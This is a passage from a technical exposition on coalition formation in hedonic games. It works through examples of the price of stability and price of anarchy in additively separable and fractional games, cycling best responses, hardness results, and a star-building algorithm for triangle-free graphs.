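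A small example shows that this can make the optimum unstable. Suppose the trio {1, 2, 3} is worth 1 to each member and the pair {1, 4} is worth 1.2 to each member. The pairs {2, 4} and {3, 4} are worth −10 each, and all other coalitions are worth 0. The optimum keeps the trio together and has welfare 3. Agent 1 gains 0.2 by leaving to join agent 4. Welfare is then 2.4, and no agent wants to move. Every Nash stable partition has this welfare, so the price of stability is 1.25.

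### Stable partitions far below the optimum

A price of stability of 1 says nothing about the other stable partitions, which can be very bad even with four agents. Let the values be

- $ab=cd=1$,
- $ac=bd=10$,
- $ad=bc=-10$.

The optimum is {a, c}, {b, d}, where each agent gets 10 and welfare is 40. In the partition {a, b}, {c, d}, each agent gets only 1 and welfare is 4, but the partition is Nash stable. If $a$ joined $c$ and $d$, its utility would be 10 − 10 = 0, and the same holds for each of the others. An agent that left to be alone would also get 0.

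Both partitions are within reach of agents who start alone:

| Step | Towards {a, b}, {c, d} | Welfare | Towards {a, c}, {b, d} | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | everyone alone | 0 | everyone alone | 0 |
| 1 | a joins b and gains 1 | 2 | a joins c and gains 10 | 20 |
| 2 | c joins d and gains 1 | 4 | b joins d and gains 10 | 40 |

Welfare rises by twice the mover's gain at every step in both columns. The potential argument guarantees that the moves eventually stop, but they can stop at a local maximum with low welfare. To get from the bad partition to the good one, a player has to accept a loss first. If $b$ went alone, it would lose 1 and welfare would fall to 2. Then $c$ would leave $d$ for $a$, gaining 9, and $b$ would join $d$, gaining 10. Swapping $b$ and $c$ would reach the good partition in one step, but Nash stability considers only one mover at a time.

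The grand coalition is the only other Nash stable partition and also has welfare 4, so the price of anarchy is 10. Replacing 10 by any larger number $W$ (and −10 by $-W$) raises the optimal welfare to $4W$ and leaves the welfare of the other two stable partitions at 4. The price of anarchy is then $W$, so it is unbounded for symmetric games, even with only four agents.

In this game, agents who start alone and always play best responses do reach the optimum. The first mover picks the partner worth $W$, and the remaining two then pair up. But best responses don't guarantee this in general. Take $ab=cd=1$, $bc=W$, $ac=bd=-W$ and $ad=0$. The optimum puts $b$ and $c$ together, for a welfare of $2W$. If $a$ moves first, it joins $b$, and if $d$ moves next, it joins $c$. Now neither $b$ nor $c$ will join the other, because the other's partner would contribute $-W$ and cancel the gain, so welfare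 stays at 4. *Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Social Context* (Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj, 2021) uses a similar game to show that the price of anarchy is unbounded.

These examples need negative values. If all values are at least 0, an agent in a stable partition gets at least the value of its favourite partner, since otherwise it would join that partner. No partition can give it more than $n-1$ times that value, so the price of anarchy is at most $n-1$. The grand coalition is also both optimal and stable in these games. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, note that a stable partition is just as easy to find when all agents dislike one another, since leaving every agent alone is stable. Finding a stable partition is hard only in games with values of both signs.

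### One agent seeks and the other flees

Without symmetry, the first step of the proof still works but the second does not. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe, in *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, split the change in welfare into the parts due to the mover, the coalition it joins and the coalition it leaves:

$$\Delta SW=d+\sum_{j\in D}v_j(i)-\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}}v_j(i).$$

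The mover's gain $d$ depends on how much $i$ values the others, while the two sums depend on how much the others value $i$. In a symmetric game, $i$ and each other player value each other equally, so the two sums add up to $d$. In an asymmetric game they can add up to anything, including a loss larger than $d$.

Without symmetry, even a game with two agents can lack a Nash stable partition. In one example, a seeker values a fleer at 2, and the fleer values the seeker at −1. When they are apart, the seeker gains 2 by joining the fleer, which raises welfare by 1. When they are together, the fleer gains 1 by leaving, which lowers welfare by 1. These are the only two partitions, so the game has no Nash stable partition and the moves repeat forever. The price of stability is therefore undefined, even though the optimum has a welfare of 1.

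Longer chases can look more like ordinary politics. Igarashi and Elkind (2016), in *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication*, describe a parliament with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party. The left values the centre at 1 and the right at −2. The centre values the left at 2 and the right at 0. The right values the centre at 2 and the left at 0. Start with the left and the centre in coalition:

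| Move | Mover's gain | Change for the others | Welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: {left, centre}, {right} | | | 3 |
| The right joins them | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| The left walks out | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| The centre leaves the right for the left | 2 | −1 | 3 |

After three moves the parties are back where they started. Each party gains when it moves, and these gains total 5 per round, but the moves also reduce the other parties' utilities by a total of 5. In Igarashi and Elkind's model the left and the right can't form a coalition without the centre, but dropping this restriction doesn't create a stable partition, because the left would not stay in a coalition with only the right.

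Some asymmetric games, such as the one with the three runners, have a stable partition. But Brandt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete, even if every agent values each of the others at either 1 or −1.

The existence of a stable partition doesn't limit the price of stability either. Let Ann and Carl value each other at 1. Bob values Ann at a large $W$ and Carl at $-2W$. Ann values Bob at $-1$, and Carl values him at 0. The optimum puts Ann and Bob together, for a welfare of $W-1$, but Ann would rather be with Carl. Bob won't follow her, since he would get $W-2W=-W$. The only Nash stable partition is {Ann, Carl}, {Bob}, with a welfare of 2. The price of stability is therefore $(W-1)/2$, which grows without limit as $W$ increases.

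### Agents who care about their friends' utility

Symmetric values no longer guarantee a stable optimum if agents also care how their friends are doing. Monaco and colleagues introduced a model of this in *Hedonic Games with Social Context* and gave the full proofs in the 2021 paper. Pairs of agents still have symmetric values $v_{ij}$, but a separate graph, which need not match those values, records who is friends with whom. For example, employees who work badly together can be friends, and relatives of different ages may belong in different online groups but still care about each other's happiness.

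Write $\bar u_i$ for agent $i$'s direct utility, the sum of its values for the members of its own coalition. Its full utility adds the direct utilities of its friends, wherever they are, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$u_i=\bar u_i+\alpha\sum_{j\text{ a friend of }i}\bar u_j.$$

This is the ordinary symmetric game when $\alpha=0$. With $\alpha>0$, the game is no longer hedonic in the strict sense, because an agent can care about a coalition it doesn't belong to.

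Concern for friends can change which partitions are stable. In one of Monaco and colleagues' examples, agent 2 values agent 1 at 3 and agent 3 at 2, and agents 1 and 3 dislike each other too much for all three to share a coalition. A selfish agent 2 stays with agent 1. If agents 2 and 3 are friends and $\alpha=1$, agent 2 leaves for agent 3, because its own gain of 2 plus its friend's gain of 2 exceeds the 3 it gets from agent 1.

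The game still has a potential function. Add up the values of all pairs that share a coalition, and multiply the value by $1+\alpha$ if the pair are friends:

$$\Phi=\sum_{\substack{\{i,j\}\text{ in the same}\\ \text{coalition}}}v'_{ij},\qquad v'_{ij}=\begin{cases}(1+\alpha)\,v_{ij}&\text{if } i,j \text{ are friends,}\\ v_{ij}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When $i$ moves, its direct utility changes by its values for its new companions minus those for its old ones. A friend $j$'s direct utility changes only if $i$ joins or leaves $j$'s coalition. It then rises or falls by $v_{ij}$, and $i$ gives this change weight $\alpha$. So $i$'s total utility gains $(1+\alpha)v_{ij}$ for each friend it joins and $v_{ij}$ for each other new companion, and loses the corresponding amounts for those it leaves. This equals the change in $\Phi$, so every sequence of deviations ends and a Nash stable partition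 always exists.

But $\Phi$ isn't proportional to welfare in general. Monaco and colleagues measure welfare in two ways, as the sum of direct utilities or as the sum of full utilities. The first counts each pair's value $v_{ij}$ twice, whether or not the two are friends. The second counts it $2+\alpha(f_i+f_j)$ times, where $f_i$ is the number of friends $i$ has, because each friend of $i$ or $j$ also counts that agent's direct utility with weight $\alpha$. A mover considers its own friends but ignores everyone else's. The potential and both welfare measures are proportional only in special cases, such as when nobody has any friends or everybody is friends with everybody.

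If no value is negative, the grand coalition is stable and optimal under both measures, so the price of stability is 1. For even $n$, the worst-case price of anarchy in these games lies between $(1+\alpha)\tfrac n2-\alpha$ and $(1+\alpha)(n-1)$. With 100 agents, the lower bound is 50 for selfish agents and 99 for $\alpha=1$. The lower bound comes from an example that splits the agents into two sides and gives each agent one friend on the other side. Friends value each other at $1/(1+\alpha)$, agents on opposite sides who aren't friends value each other at 1, and agents on the same side value each other at 0. The agents would do much better in one large group, but if everyone is paired with their friend, nobody gains by moving to another pair, because the mover would leave its friend with nothing.

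With negative values, the price of stability is unbounded. The proof needs only three agents. Let $v_{12}=v_{23}=1$ and $v_{13}=-(1+\varepsilon)$ with $0<\varepsilon<\alpha$. Agent 2 is friends with both of the others, who aren't friends with each other. In every Nash stable partition all three are together, because somebody wants to move in each of the other cases:

- If all three are apart, agent 1 joins agent 2, which raises its utility from 0 to $1+\alpha$.
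- If agents 1 and 2 are together, agent 3 has a utility of $\alpha$, all of it from agent 2's happiness. By joining them it lowers its direct utility to $-\varepsilon$ but raises agent 2's from 1 to 2. Its full utility becomes $2\alpha-\varepsilon$, which is more than $\alpha$.
- If agents 2 and 3 are together, agent 1 joins them for the same reason.
- If agents 1 and 3 are together, agent 1 leaves, which raises its utility from $-1-\varepsilon$ to 0.

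The direct utilities in the group of three are $-\varepsilon$, 2 and $-\varepsilon$, for a total of $2-2\varepsilon$. Leaving agent 1 or agent 3 alone would give a total of 2. The price of stability in this game under the first welfare measure is therefore $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. Since $\varepsilon$ can take any value below $\alpha$, this ratio can grow without bound as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

The sum of full utilities can even be negative in every stable partition. Give agent 3 ten more friends, whose values for everyone are 0. They never affect anyone's decision, because their direct utility is always 0, but they care about agent 3. With $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the optimum has agents 2 and 3 together and agent 1 elsewhere. Agent 1 then joins them:

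| Agent | Direct utility before | Full utility before | Direct utility after | Full utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Each of the ten friends | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 15 | 1 | −1 |

Agent 1 gains 0.5, and the potential rises equally, from 2 to 2.5, but welfare falls by 16. The new pair of agents 1 and 3, worth −1.5, is counted once in the potential but 14 times in the sum of full utilities, because agent 3 has many friends. Welfare is −1 in every stable partition, and the ratio of 15 to −1 is no longer a useful measure.

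In the matching games of Anshelevich and colleagues, concern for others instead lowered the price of stability, because players gave some weight to the partners left behind. But agent 1 gives no weight to agent 3, the only agent whose direct utility falls when agent 1 arrives.

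## Fractional games on general graphs: costly stability and cycling best responses

In a symmetric additively separable game, a pair adds the same amount to welfare no matter who else is in the coalition. In a fractional game, every extra member increases the divisor, so a newcomer can hurt agents who are indifferent to it and sometimes agents who like it. We keep the values symmetric, with one weight $w_{ij}$ per pair, so each game is a weighted graph.

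Suppose agent $i$ leaves coalition $C$, which has $c$ members including $i$, and joins coalition $D$, which has $d$ members. Its gain is

$$g=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{j\in D}w_{ij}-\frac1c\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}}w_{ij}.$$

With additive utilities, welfare would rise by $2g$. Here two more terms appear:

$$\Delta SW=2g-\frac{SW(D)}{d+1}+\frac{SW(C\setminus\{i\})}{c},$$

where $SW(D)$ is the total utility in $D$ before $i$ arrives and $SW(C\setminus\{i\})$ is the total utility of the agents left behind after $i$ has gone. The members of $D$ used to divide by $d$ and now divide by $d+1$, which costs them a share $1/(d+1)$ of what they had. The agents left behind benefit from the opposite effect. Neither term depends on how much the mover gains, so an agent that gains almost nothing can do great damage by entering a coalition that was doing well.

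For agent $x$ in the earlier ten-agent game, the three terms are 1/12, −3/7 and 1/3, which add up to the loss of 1/84.

Weights make the welfare loss worse. In an unweighted graph game, an agent never loses when a friend joins its coalition, because the friend adds 1 to the sum and the average was below 1. With weights, an agent that values its only partner at 10 has a utility of 5, and adding a third member whom it values at 1 lowers this to 11/3. Aziz and colleagues compare this to the "Mere Addition Paradox" in population ethics, in which adding people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse when judged by average well-being.

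### Which games have a stable partition

If no weight is negative, the grand coalition is always Nash stable, because an agent who leaves it ends up alone with utility 0. With negative weights, there may be no stable partition, even though the values are symmetric. Bilò and colleagues show this with an example of four agents, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. Agent $p$ has an edge of weight 10 to each of $r$ and $s$, and an edge of weight 1 to $q$. The edge between $r$ and $s$ has weight $-M$, with $M>10$. All other weights are 0.

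The rivals can't share a coalition, since each would have a negative utility and would rather be alone. The hanger-on $q$ gets utility only from $p$ and so follows $p$ everywhere. This leaves two cases:

- If $p$ and $q$ are together without a rival, either rival gains 10/3 by joining them.
- If they are with one rival, $p$ has a utility of 11/3. It gets 5 by joining the other rival, who is alone.

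In the second case, $q$ then follows $p$, which again lowers $p$'s utility to 11/3, and $p$ goes back to the first rival. This cycle repeats forever. With additive utilities, $p$ would stay, because it would have 11 with $q$ and one rival but only 10 with the other rival.

Deciding whether a fractional game has a Nash stable partition is NP-complete even when values are symmetric, as *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier results. From here on, all weights are at least 0, so a stable partition always exists and both ratios are well defined.

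### The worst stable partition

The price of anarchy is at most $n-1$, by nearly the same argument as for additive utilities. Let $W_u$ be the largest weight on any of agent $u$'s edges. In a stable partition, $u$ has utility at least $W_u/n$, because it either shares a coalition with its favourite partner or could join that partner's coalition, and no coalition has more than $n$ members. In any partition, an agent in a coalition of size $s$ gets at most $\frac{s-1}{s}W_u$, which is at most $\frac{n-1}{n}W_u$. Summing each bound over all agents and dividing the upper bound by the lower gives $n-1$.

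Bilò and colleagues show that this bound has the right order of magnitude even for an unweighted path, in which each agent is friends only with the agents next to it in a line. The grand coalition is stable and has $n-1$ edges, so its welfare is $2(n-1)/n$, which is always below 2. If $n$ is even, the agents can instead split into neighbouring pairs, which gives each agent 1/2 and a total of $n/2$. With 100 agents, the pairs have a welfare of 50 and the grand coalition has 1.98, a ratio of about 25, compared with the upper bound of 99.

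The pairs are stable too, because an agent who joined a neighbouring pair would get 1/3 instead of 1/2. So on a path, a coach who can suggest a partition loses no welfare by suggesting a stable one.

### One heavy edge

With weights, a suggestion may not help at all. Bilò and colleagues prove this with a star, in which one agent is the centre and the others have an edge only to the centre. One of these edges has a large weight $W$ and the other $n-2$ have weight 1. The optimum puts the centre and its heavy partner together and has a welfare of $W$. But every light agent has a utility of 0 unless it is with the centre, so in a stable partition they have all joined it. The heavy partner also has to be there, for the same reason. The grand coalition is therefore the only stable partition, and the price of stability is

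$$\frac{W}{2(W+n-2)/n}=\frac{Wn}{2(W+n-2)},$$

which tends to $n/2$ as $W$ grows.

For ten agents and $W=100$, the moves from the optimum go as follows:

| Light agents in the coalition | Gain of the latest one | Centre's utility | Heavy partner's utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33.7 | 33.3 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 25.5 | 25 | 51 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
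| 8 | 1/10 | 10.8 | 10 | 21.6 |

At the end, the eight light agents have 0.8 between them, and the original pair has lost 79.2. Every sequence of deviations from this optimum stops after exactly $n-2$ moves, so cycling does not contribute to the loss. The moves end in a partition with low welfare, and no stable partition is better.

The price of stability can't exceed the price of anarchy, so its worst case over games with non-negative weights lies between about $n/2$ and $n-1$.

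### A clique with pendant friends

The star example depends on one edge being worth far more than the others, which can't happen in an unweighted graph. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2015) proved a lower bound of 2 for that case in *On the Price of Stability of Fractional Hedonic Games*. Their graph has a clique of $h+2$ agents. In the clique, $h$ agents each have one more friend, a pendant agent with no other friends. The other two, the special agents, have no pendant.

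The grand coalition is again the only stable partition. The proof has three steps:

1. Each pendant is with its only friend, since it would otherwise have a utility of 0.
2. The two special agents are together. Suppose they were apart, in coalitions with $k$ and $l$ clique members. Every clique member except the special one brings its pendant, so the first coalition has $2k-1$ agents and its special agent gets $(k-1)/(2k-1)$, which is less than 1/2. By moving to the second coalition it would get $l/(2l)=1/2$.
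3. All other clique members are with the special agents. In a coalition of $m$ clique members and their $m$ pendants, each clique member has $m$ friends among $2m$ agents and gets exactly 1/2. The coalition with the special agents, if it has $s$ members, contains $(s+2)/2$ clique members. A newcomer from the clique would get $\frac{s+2}{2(s+1)}$, which is slightly more than 1/2.

The third step is crucial. The two special agents have no pendants, so their coalition always has slightly more clique members than pendants, and this small surplus is enough to make everyone else join.

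The optimum has a welfare of $h+1$. One way to reach it is to pair each pendant with its friend and the two special agents with each other. For $h=3$ this gives 4, and the agents can move from there to the grand coalition in six steps. Call the clique members $x_1,\dots,x_5$, with $x_4$ and $x_5$ special, and the pendants $y_1,y_2,y_3$:

| Move to the special agents' coalition | Mover's gain | Social welfare afterwards |
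|---|---|---|
| Start: four pairs | | 4 |
| $x_1$ leaves its pendant | 1/6 | 4 |
| $y_1$ follows | 1/4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ leaves its pendant | 1/10 | 3.8 |
| $y_2$ follows | 1/6 | 3.67 |
| $x_3$ leaves its pendant | 1/14 | 3.43 |
| $y_3$ follows | 1/8 | 3.25 |

In the grand coalition $x_1,x_2,x_3$ get 5/8 each, the special agents 1/2 each and the pendants 1/8 each. The price of stability is 4/3.25, or about 1.23. For general $h$ it is

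$$\frac{2(h+1)^2}{h^2+5h+2},$$

which is about 1.94 for $h=100$ and tends to 2. In a large game of this kind, the clique members end up with about 1/2 each, much as they had in pairs, while the pendants fall from 1/2 to almost nothing.

### Raising the bound to 2.22

Kaklamanis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *On the price of stability of some simple graph-based hedonic games*, extended this construction by adding agents who lose even more than the pendants do. Their graph depends on a whole number $\alpha$ and has four kinds of agents:

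- a large clique $K_1$ of about $4(\sqrt6+1)\alpha^2$ agents,
- one pendant for each member of $K_1$,
- a central clique $K_2$ of $4\alpha^2+2$ agents, who are friends with every member of every clique,
- $\alpha$ small cliques of $4\alpha$ agents each, whose only friends outside their own clique are the members of $K_2$.

In a good partition, each member of $K_1$ pairs with its pendant, $K_2$ forms a coalition with one small clique, and each remaining small clique forms its own coalition. Everyone in a clique coalition then has utility close to 1.

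To show that only the grand coalition is stable, Kaklamanis and colleagues first prove that two friends with the same other friends must share a coalition. Suppose two such friends, $x$ and $y$, are in different coalitions. If $x$ joined $y$'s coalition, it would have $y$ and all of $y$'s friends there as friends, so it would do better than $y$ does now. Stability therefore requires $x$ to be better off than $y$ already. By the same argument, $y$ must be better off than $x$, which is a contradiction. So the members of $K_2$ must share a coalition, as must the members of each small clique.

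Next, the members of $K_1$ join $K_2$. Each gets exactly 1/2 in a coalition of $K_1$ and its pendants. $K_2$ has $4\alpha^2 + 2$ agents, two more than all the small cliques combined. So even if $K_2$'s coalition already contains all the small cliques, a member of $K_1$ who is friends with everyone in $K_2$ gets slightly more than 1/2 by joining it.

Finally, no small clique can remain outside the big coalition. The pendants limit a $K_2$ agent's utility in the big coalition to about 0.61, but the agent would get at least $4\alpha/(4\alpha+1)$ by joining a separate small clique. The grand coalition is stable only because it contains every such clique.

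For large $\alpha$ the utilities are as follows, with group sizes in multiples of $4\alpha^2$:

| Group | Size | Utility in the good partition | Utility in the grand coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 3.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendants | 3.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $K_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Small cliques | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Social welfare, in multiples of $4\alpha^2$ | | 5.45 | 2.45 |

The ratio tends to $1+\sqrt6/2\approx2.22$. With $\alpha=10$, which takes about 3,560 agents, it is already 2.20.

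The $\sqrt6$ comes from choosing the best size for $K_1$. If $K_1$ has $k$ times $4\alpha^2$ members, the ratio for large $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{2(k+1)(k+2)}{k^2+2k+3}.$$

This ratio is largest at $k=1+\sqrt6$. As $k$ grows further, the central and small cliques have a negligible effect on the ratio, which falls back to 2, the value for the simple clique with pendants.

### Best responses that never stop

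In these examples the moves reach a stable partition, though a poor one. They may also never reach one. Bilò and colleagues prove this with an unweighted bipartite graph of 43 agents. Two hubs, $x$ and $y$, aren't friends with each other. Each has ten private friends, who have no other friends, and there are also 21 common friends, who are friends with both hubs and nobody else. At the start each hub is with its private friends and the common friends form a third coalition. The following 24 moves are all best responses:

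| Moves | Mover's utility before | Mover's utility after | Social welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3.64 |
| $x$ joins the common friends | 10/11 | 21/22 | 3.73 |
| $y$ joins them too | 10/11 | 21/23 | 3.65 |
| Five private friends of each hub follow, one by one | 0 | 1/24 falling to 1/33 | 3.15 |
| $x$ returns to its other five private friends | 26/33 | 5/6 | 3.29 |
| $y$ does the same | 26/32 | 5/6 | 3.33 |
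| The ten followers return to their hubs, one by one | 0 | 1/7 falling to 1/11 | 3.64 |

Each hub leaves for a larger group of friends, and its followers then crowd that group until the hub prefers the friends it left. After 24 moves everyone is back where they started.

A potential function for this game would have to increase 24 times and then return to its starting value, which is impossible. This rules out even a function that is only required to increase when an agent makes a best response. The potential method therefore can't bound the price of stability for the whole class. Agents who start at the optimum are not guaranteed to reach a stable outcome, and if they do, no potential function limits how much welfare they lose before reaching it.

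The cycle depends on ten of the private friends never getting a turn, so choosing the order of moves more carefully, as Bilò and colleagues do for graphs without triangles, might still lead to a stable partition. When $x$ leaves, all ten of its private friends would like to follow, and if they did, $x$ would have nobody to return to. The game also has a stable partition with welfare 3.81, higher than that of any partition in the cycle. In it, each hub keeps its ten private friends, and one hub has ten of the common friends and the other hub has eleven.

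Zech and Bullinger study how hard it is to predict whether the moves will stop. Deciding whether *some* sequence of deviations from a given partition reaches a stable one is computationally hard for fractional, additively separable and modified fractional games, and so is deciding whether *every* sequence does. Earlier hardness proofs built a special game for each case. Zech and Bullinger instead prove general theorems that use a suitable game without a stable partition as a component, whatever its internal structure. The theorems cover Nash stability and most reasonable notions between it and contractual individual stability.

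### The missing upper bound

As of late 2026, the best known upper bound on the price of stability for general unweighted graphs appears to be $n-1$, which follows from the price of anarchy. With 100 agents, the worst case is between roughly 2 and 99. In 2018 Bilò and colleagues called this gap their main open problem. In 2020 Kaklamanis and colleagues conjectured that the price of stability is bounded by a constant, but could not prove it. A bound of 4 holds for graphs that have a 2-strong Nash stable partition, but not every graph has one.

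A counterexample to the conjecture would have to use sparse graphs. The welfare of the grand coalition is $2m/n$, where $m$ is the number of edges, which is also the average number of friends per agent. Every agent's utility is below 1, so the optimum is below $n$. Since the grand coalition is stable, the price of stability is less than $n$ divided by the average number of friends. For example, if agents are friends with a tenth of the others on average, the ratio is at most about 10, no matter how many agents there are. Both clique constructions are dense in this sense, so making them larger can't produce an unbounded ratio. An unbounded ratio would require a family of graphs in which the average share of the others that an agent is friends with tends to zero, and every stable partition has welfare far below the optimum. Long paths meet the first condition but not the second, because dividing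 them into pairs of neighbors gives a stable partition with good welfare.

Even where a good stable partition exists, finding the best one is NP-hard. Bilò and colleagues prove this by reduction from the exact cover problem, which asks whether some of the sets in a list of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. They turn each set into a clique of four agents $a,b,c,d$, and each element into an agent who is friends with $a$ and $b$ in the clique of every set that contains it.

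A clique on its own has a welfare of 3. If it takes in element agents, the best it can do is:

| Element agents taken in | Best arrangement | Social welfare | Surplus over 3, per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five together | 16/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | $a,b$ with both elements; $c,d$ as a pair | 7/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | $a,b$ with all three elements; $c,d$ as a pair | 19/5 | 4/15 |

The surplus per element is highest when a clique is joined by all three of its elements, so welfare can reach its upper bound only if every element belongs to a full group of three. This is possible exactly when an exact cover exists. Bilò and colleagues check that the resulting partition is Nash stable. An algorithm that computed either the social optimum or the best stable partition would therefore solve exact cover.

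Unless P = NP, this rules out a fast exact method, but there could still be a fast way to find a stable partition that is nearly as good. Bilò and colleagues list whether one exists for general unweighted graphs as another open question.

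## Fractional games on graphs without triangles: bounds from controlled deviations

The graphs in the last section on which stability greatly reduced welfare all contain large cliques, and therefore triangles. On unweighted graphs without triangles, stability reduces welfare much less. Bilò and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a stable partition with a constant share of the optimal welfare on every such graph. The class includes all bipartite graphs, in which agents on the same side are never friends, as in the graphs of bakers and millers.

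Best responses can still cycle on these graphs, as the 43-agent example showed. The algorithm avoids cycles by controlling who moves and in what order.

It works with coalitions that are stars. A star of $s$ agents has a centre, who is friends with everyone else in it, and $s-1$ leaves, none of whom are friends with each other. The centre's utility is $(s-1)/s$ and each leaf's is $1/s$, so the total is

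$$2-\frac2s.$$

The total welfare of a star is 1 for a pair, 4/3 for three agents and 1.6 for five, and it never reaches 2. Many small stars are therefore better than a few large ones. Ten agents have a total welfare of 5 in five pairs, but only 1.8 in a single star.

Each star contains at least one pair of friends, and no agent is in two stars. So there can't be more stars than pairs in a maximum matching, which is a largest possible set of friend pairs that share no agents. The algorithm reaches this limit.

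### Building the stars

Agents without any friends always have a utility of 0, so we leave them out. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Find a maximum matching and put each of its pairs in a coalition of its own.
2. Let each unmatched agent join a coalition that contains one of its friends.
3. As long as some leaf would gain by moving, let the worst-off of these leaves move to a coalition that it prefers.

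The second step is always possible. If two friends were both unmatched, they could form another pair, and the matching would not be maximum.

To see why the result consists of stars, suppose $v$ and $w$ are a matched pair, $u$ joins because of its friendship with $v$, and $x$ because of its friendship with $w$. Then $\{u,v\}$ and $\{w,x\}$ could replace $\{v,w\}$ in the matching and make it larger, which is impossible. So all newcomers to a pair are friends with the same member, who becomes the centre. A newcomer can't be friends with both members, since that would make a triangle, and two newcomers can't be friends with each other because both are unmatched.

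### Letting only the leaves move

Here is a small example of the third step. Agent $a$ is friends with $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, and agent $f$ is friends with $e$ and $g$. A maximum matching is $\{a,b\}$, $\{f,g\}$. Suppose $c$, $d$ and $e$ all join $a$. Agent $e$ is now one of four leaves in a star of five, but it could join its other friend $f$ in the pair:

| Agent | Utility before | Utility after $e$ moves |
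|---|---|---|
| $a$ (centre) | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| $b,c,d$ (each) | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| $e$ (mover) | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| $f$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $g$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Social welfare | 2.6 | 2.83 |

Agents $a$ and $g$ lose, but the total rises. This holds for every move from a leaf position in a star of $s$ agents to a leaf position in a star of $t$ agents. The mover gains only if $1/(t+1)>1/s$, so the old star must have at least two more agents than the new one. Welfare then changes by

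$$\frac{2}{t(t+1)}-\frac{2}{s(s-1)},$$

which is positive because $s\ge t+2$. In the example, it is 1/3 − 1/10 = 7/30.

This calculation assumes that both coalitions are still stars after the move. Two things could go wrong.

First, a member of a pair might leave, so that its partner ends up alone. Suppose $u$ and $w$ are a pair, and another star has a centre $c$ and three leaves, all of whom are also friends with $u$. Joining that star would raise $u$'s utility from 1/2 to 3/5. But each of the three leaves has a utility of only 1/4 and could get 1/3 by joining $u$ and $w$. Under the rule that the worst-off leaf moves first, a leaf therefore joins $u$ and $w$ instead, after which $u$ has 2/3 and no reason to leave. Bilò and colleagues show that this always happens, because without triangles a member of a pair can gain only by joining a star of at least four agents in which its friends are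 leaves, and those friends would then gain by joining the pair.

Second, a leaf $u$ might join a star of three or more agents because it is friends with a leaf $v$ of that star. Since $u$ isn't leaving a pair, its old star also has at least three agents. Then $u$ and $v$ could both leave and form a pair, leaving two stars behind. There would be one more star than the maximum matching allows, so $u$ and $v$ can't be friends.

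Every move therefore takes a leaf from a larger star to a smaller one, and the number of stars never changes. Welfare rises with each move, as it does in symmetric additively separable games, so the moves must end. Bilò and colleagues use the total utility of the leaves, which is always half of welfare, as a potential function. It rises by at least the order of $1/n^3$ per move and can't exceed $n/2$, so there are at most on the order of $n^4$ moves. The sum of the squared star sizes gives a better bound. It starts at no more than $n^2$ and falls by $2(s-t-1)\ge 2$ when an agent moves from a coalition of size $s$ to one of size $t\le s-2$, so there are at most $n^2/2$ moves.

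### Why the centres stay

When the third step ends, no leaf can gain by moving. But the algorithm does not check whether any centre can, and a partition is Nash stable only if no agent can gain by moving.

Let $u$ be the centre of a star of $s$ agents, so its utility is $(s-1)/s\ge 1/2$. We check whether $u$ could gain by joining a star of $t$ agents. If $u$ is friends with the centre of that star, it has no other friends there and would get at most 1/3. Otherwise its only friends there are among the $t-1$ leaves, so it would get at most $(t-1)/(t+1)$.

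If $t\le s+1$, this is at most $s/(s+2)$, which is no more than $u$ already has. If $t\ge s+2$, any friend of $u$ in the other star has utility $1/t$ and could get at least $1/(s+1)$ by joining $u$. That friend is a leaf who wants to move, so the third step hasn't ended. So $u$ cannot gain by moving once all the leaves are satisfied.

In the 43-agent game from the last section, the two hubs are the centres and don't move, so the cycle can't start. Suppose 20 of the 21 common friends start with hub $x$ and one starts with hub $y$, so the stars have 31 and 12 agents. Nine common friends then move from $x$ to $y$, one at a time, and the algorithm ends at the stable partition with welfare 3.81.

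### How much welfare the stars keep

In 2015, Bilò and colleagues proved that the price of stability on triangle-free graphs is at most 4. Their 2018 analysis of the algorithm lowered this bound to 18/7, or about 2.571.

The proof compares the algorithm's partition with one optimal coalition at a time. This is awkward at first, because the members of an optimal coalition may be scattered over many stars, and a leaf of a large star has almost no utility of its own. Bilò and colleagues therefore redistribute the welfare of each star among its members before they make the comparison. The shares don't affect anybody's decisions. They only have to add up to the star's welfare:

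| Star | Share of the centre | Share of each leaf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 agents | 7/9 | 5/18 | 4/3 |
| $s\ge4$ agents | $2-2/s$ | 0 | $2-2/s$ |

With these shares, any two friends have at least 7/9 between them. To check this, we only need to look at the friendships that can exist once the algorithm has finished. A member of a pair can't be friends with a leaf of a star of four or more, because that leaf would join the pair. Two leaves of stars of three or more can't be friends either, because they could form an additional star. Among the remaining cases, two give exactly 7/9:

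- A member of a pair and a leaf of a star of three have 1/2 + 5/18.
- The centre of a star of three and a leaf of a larger star have 7/9 + 0.

These two cases also explain the unusual fractions. A higher share for the centre of a star of three would help in the second case but hurt in the first, and the two cases are equal at 7/9.

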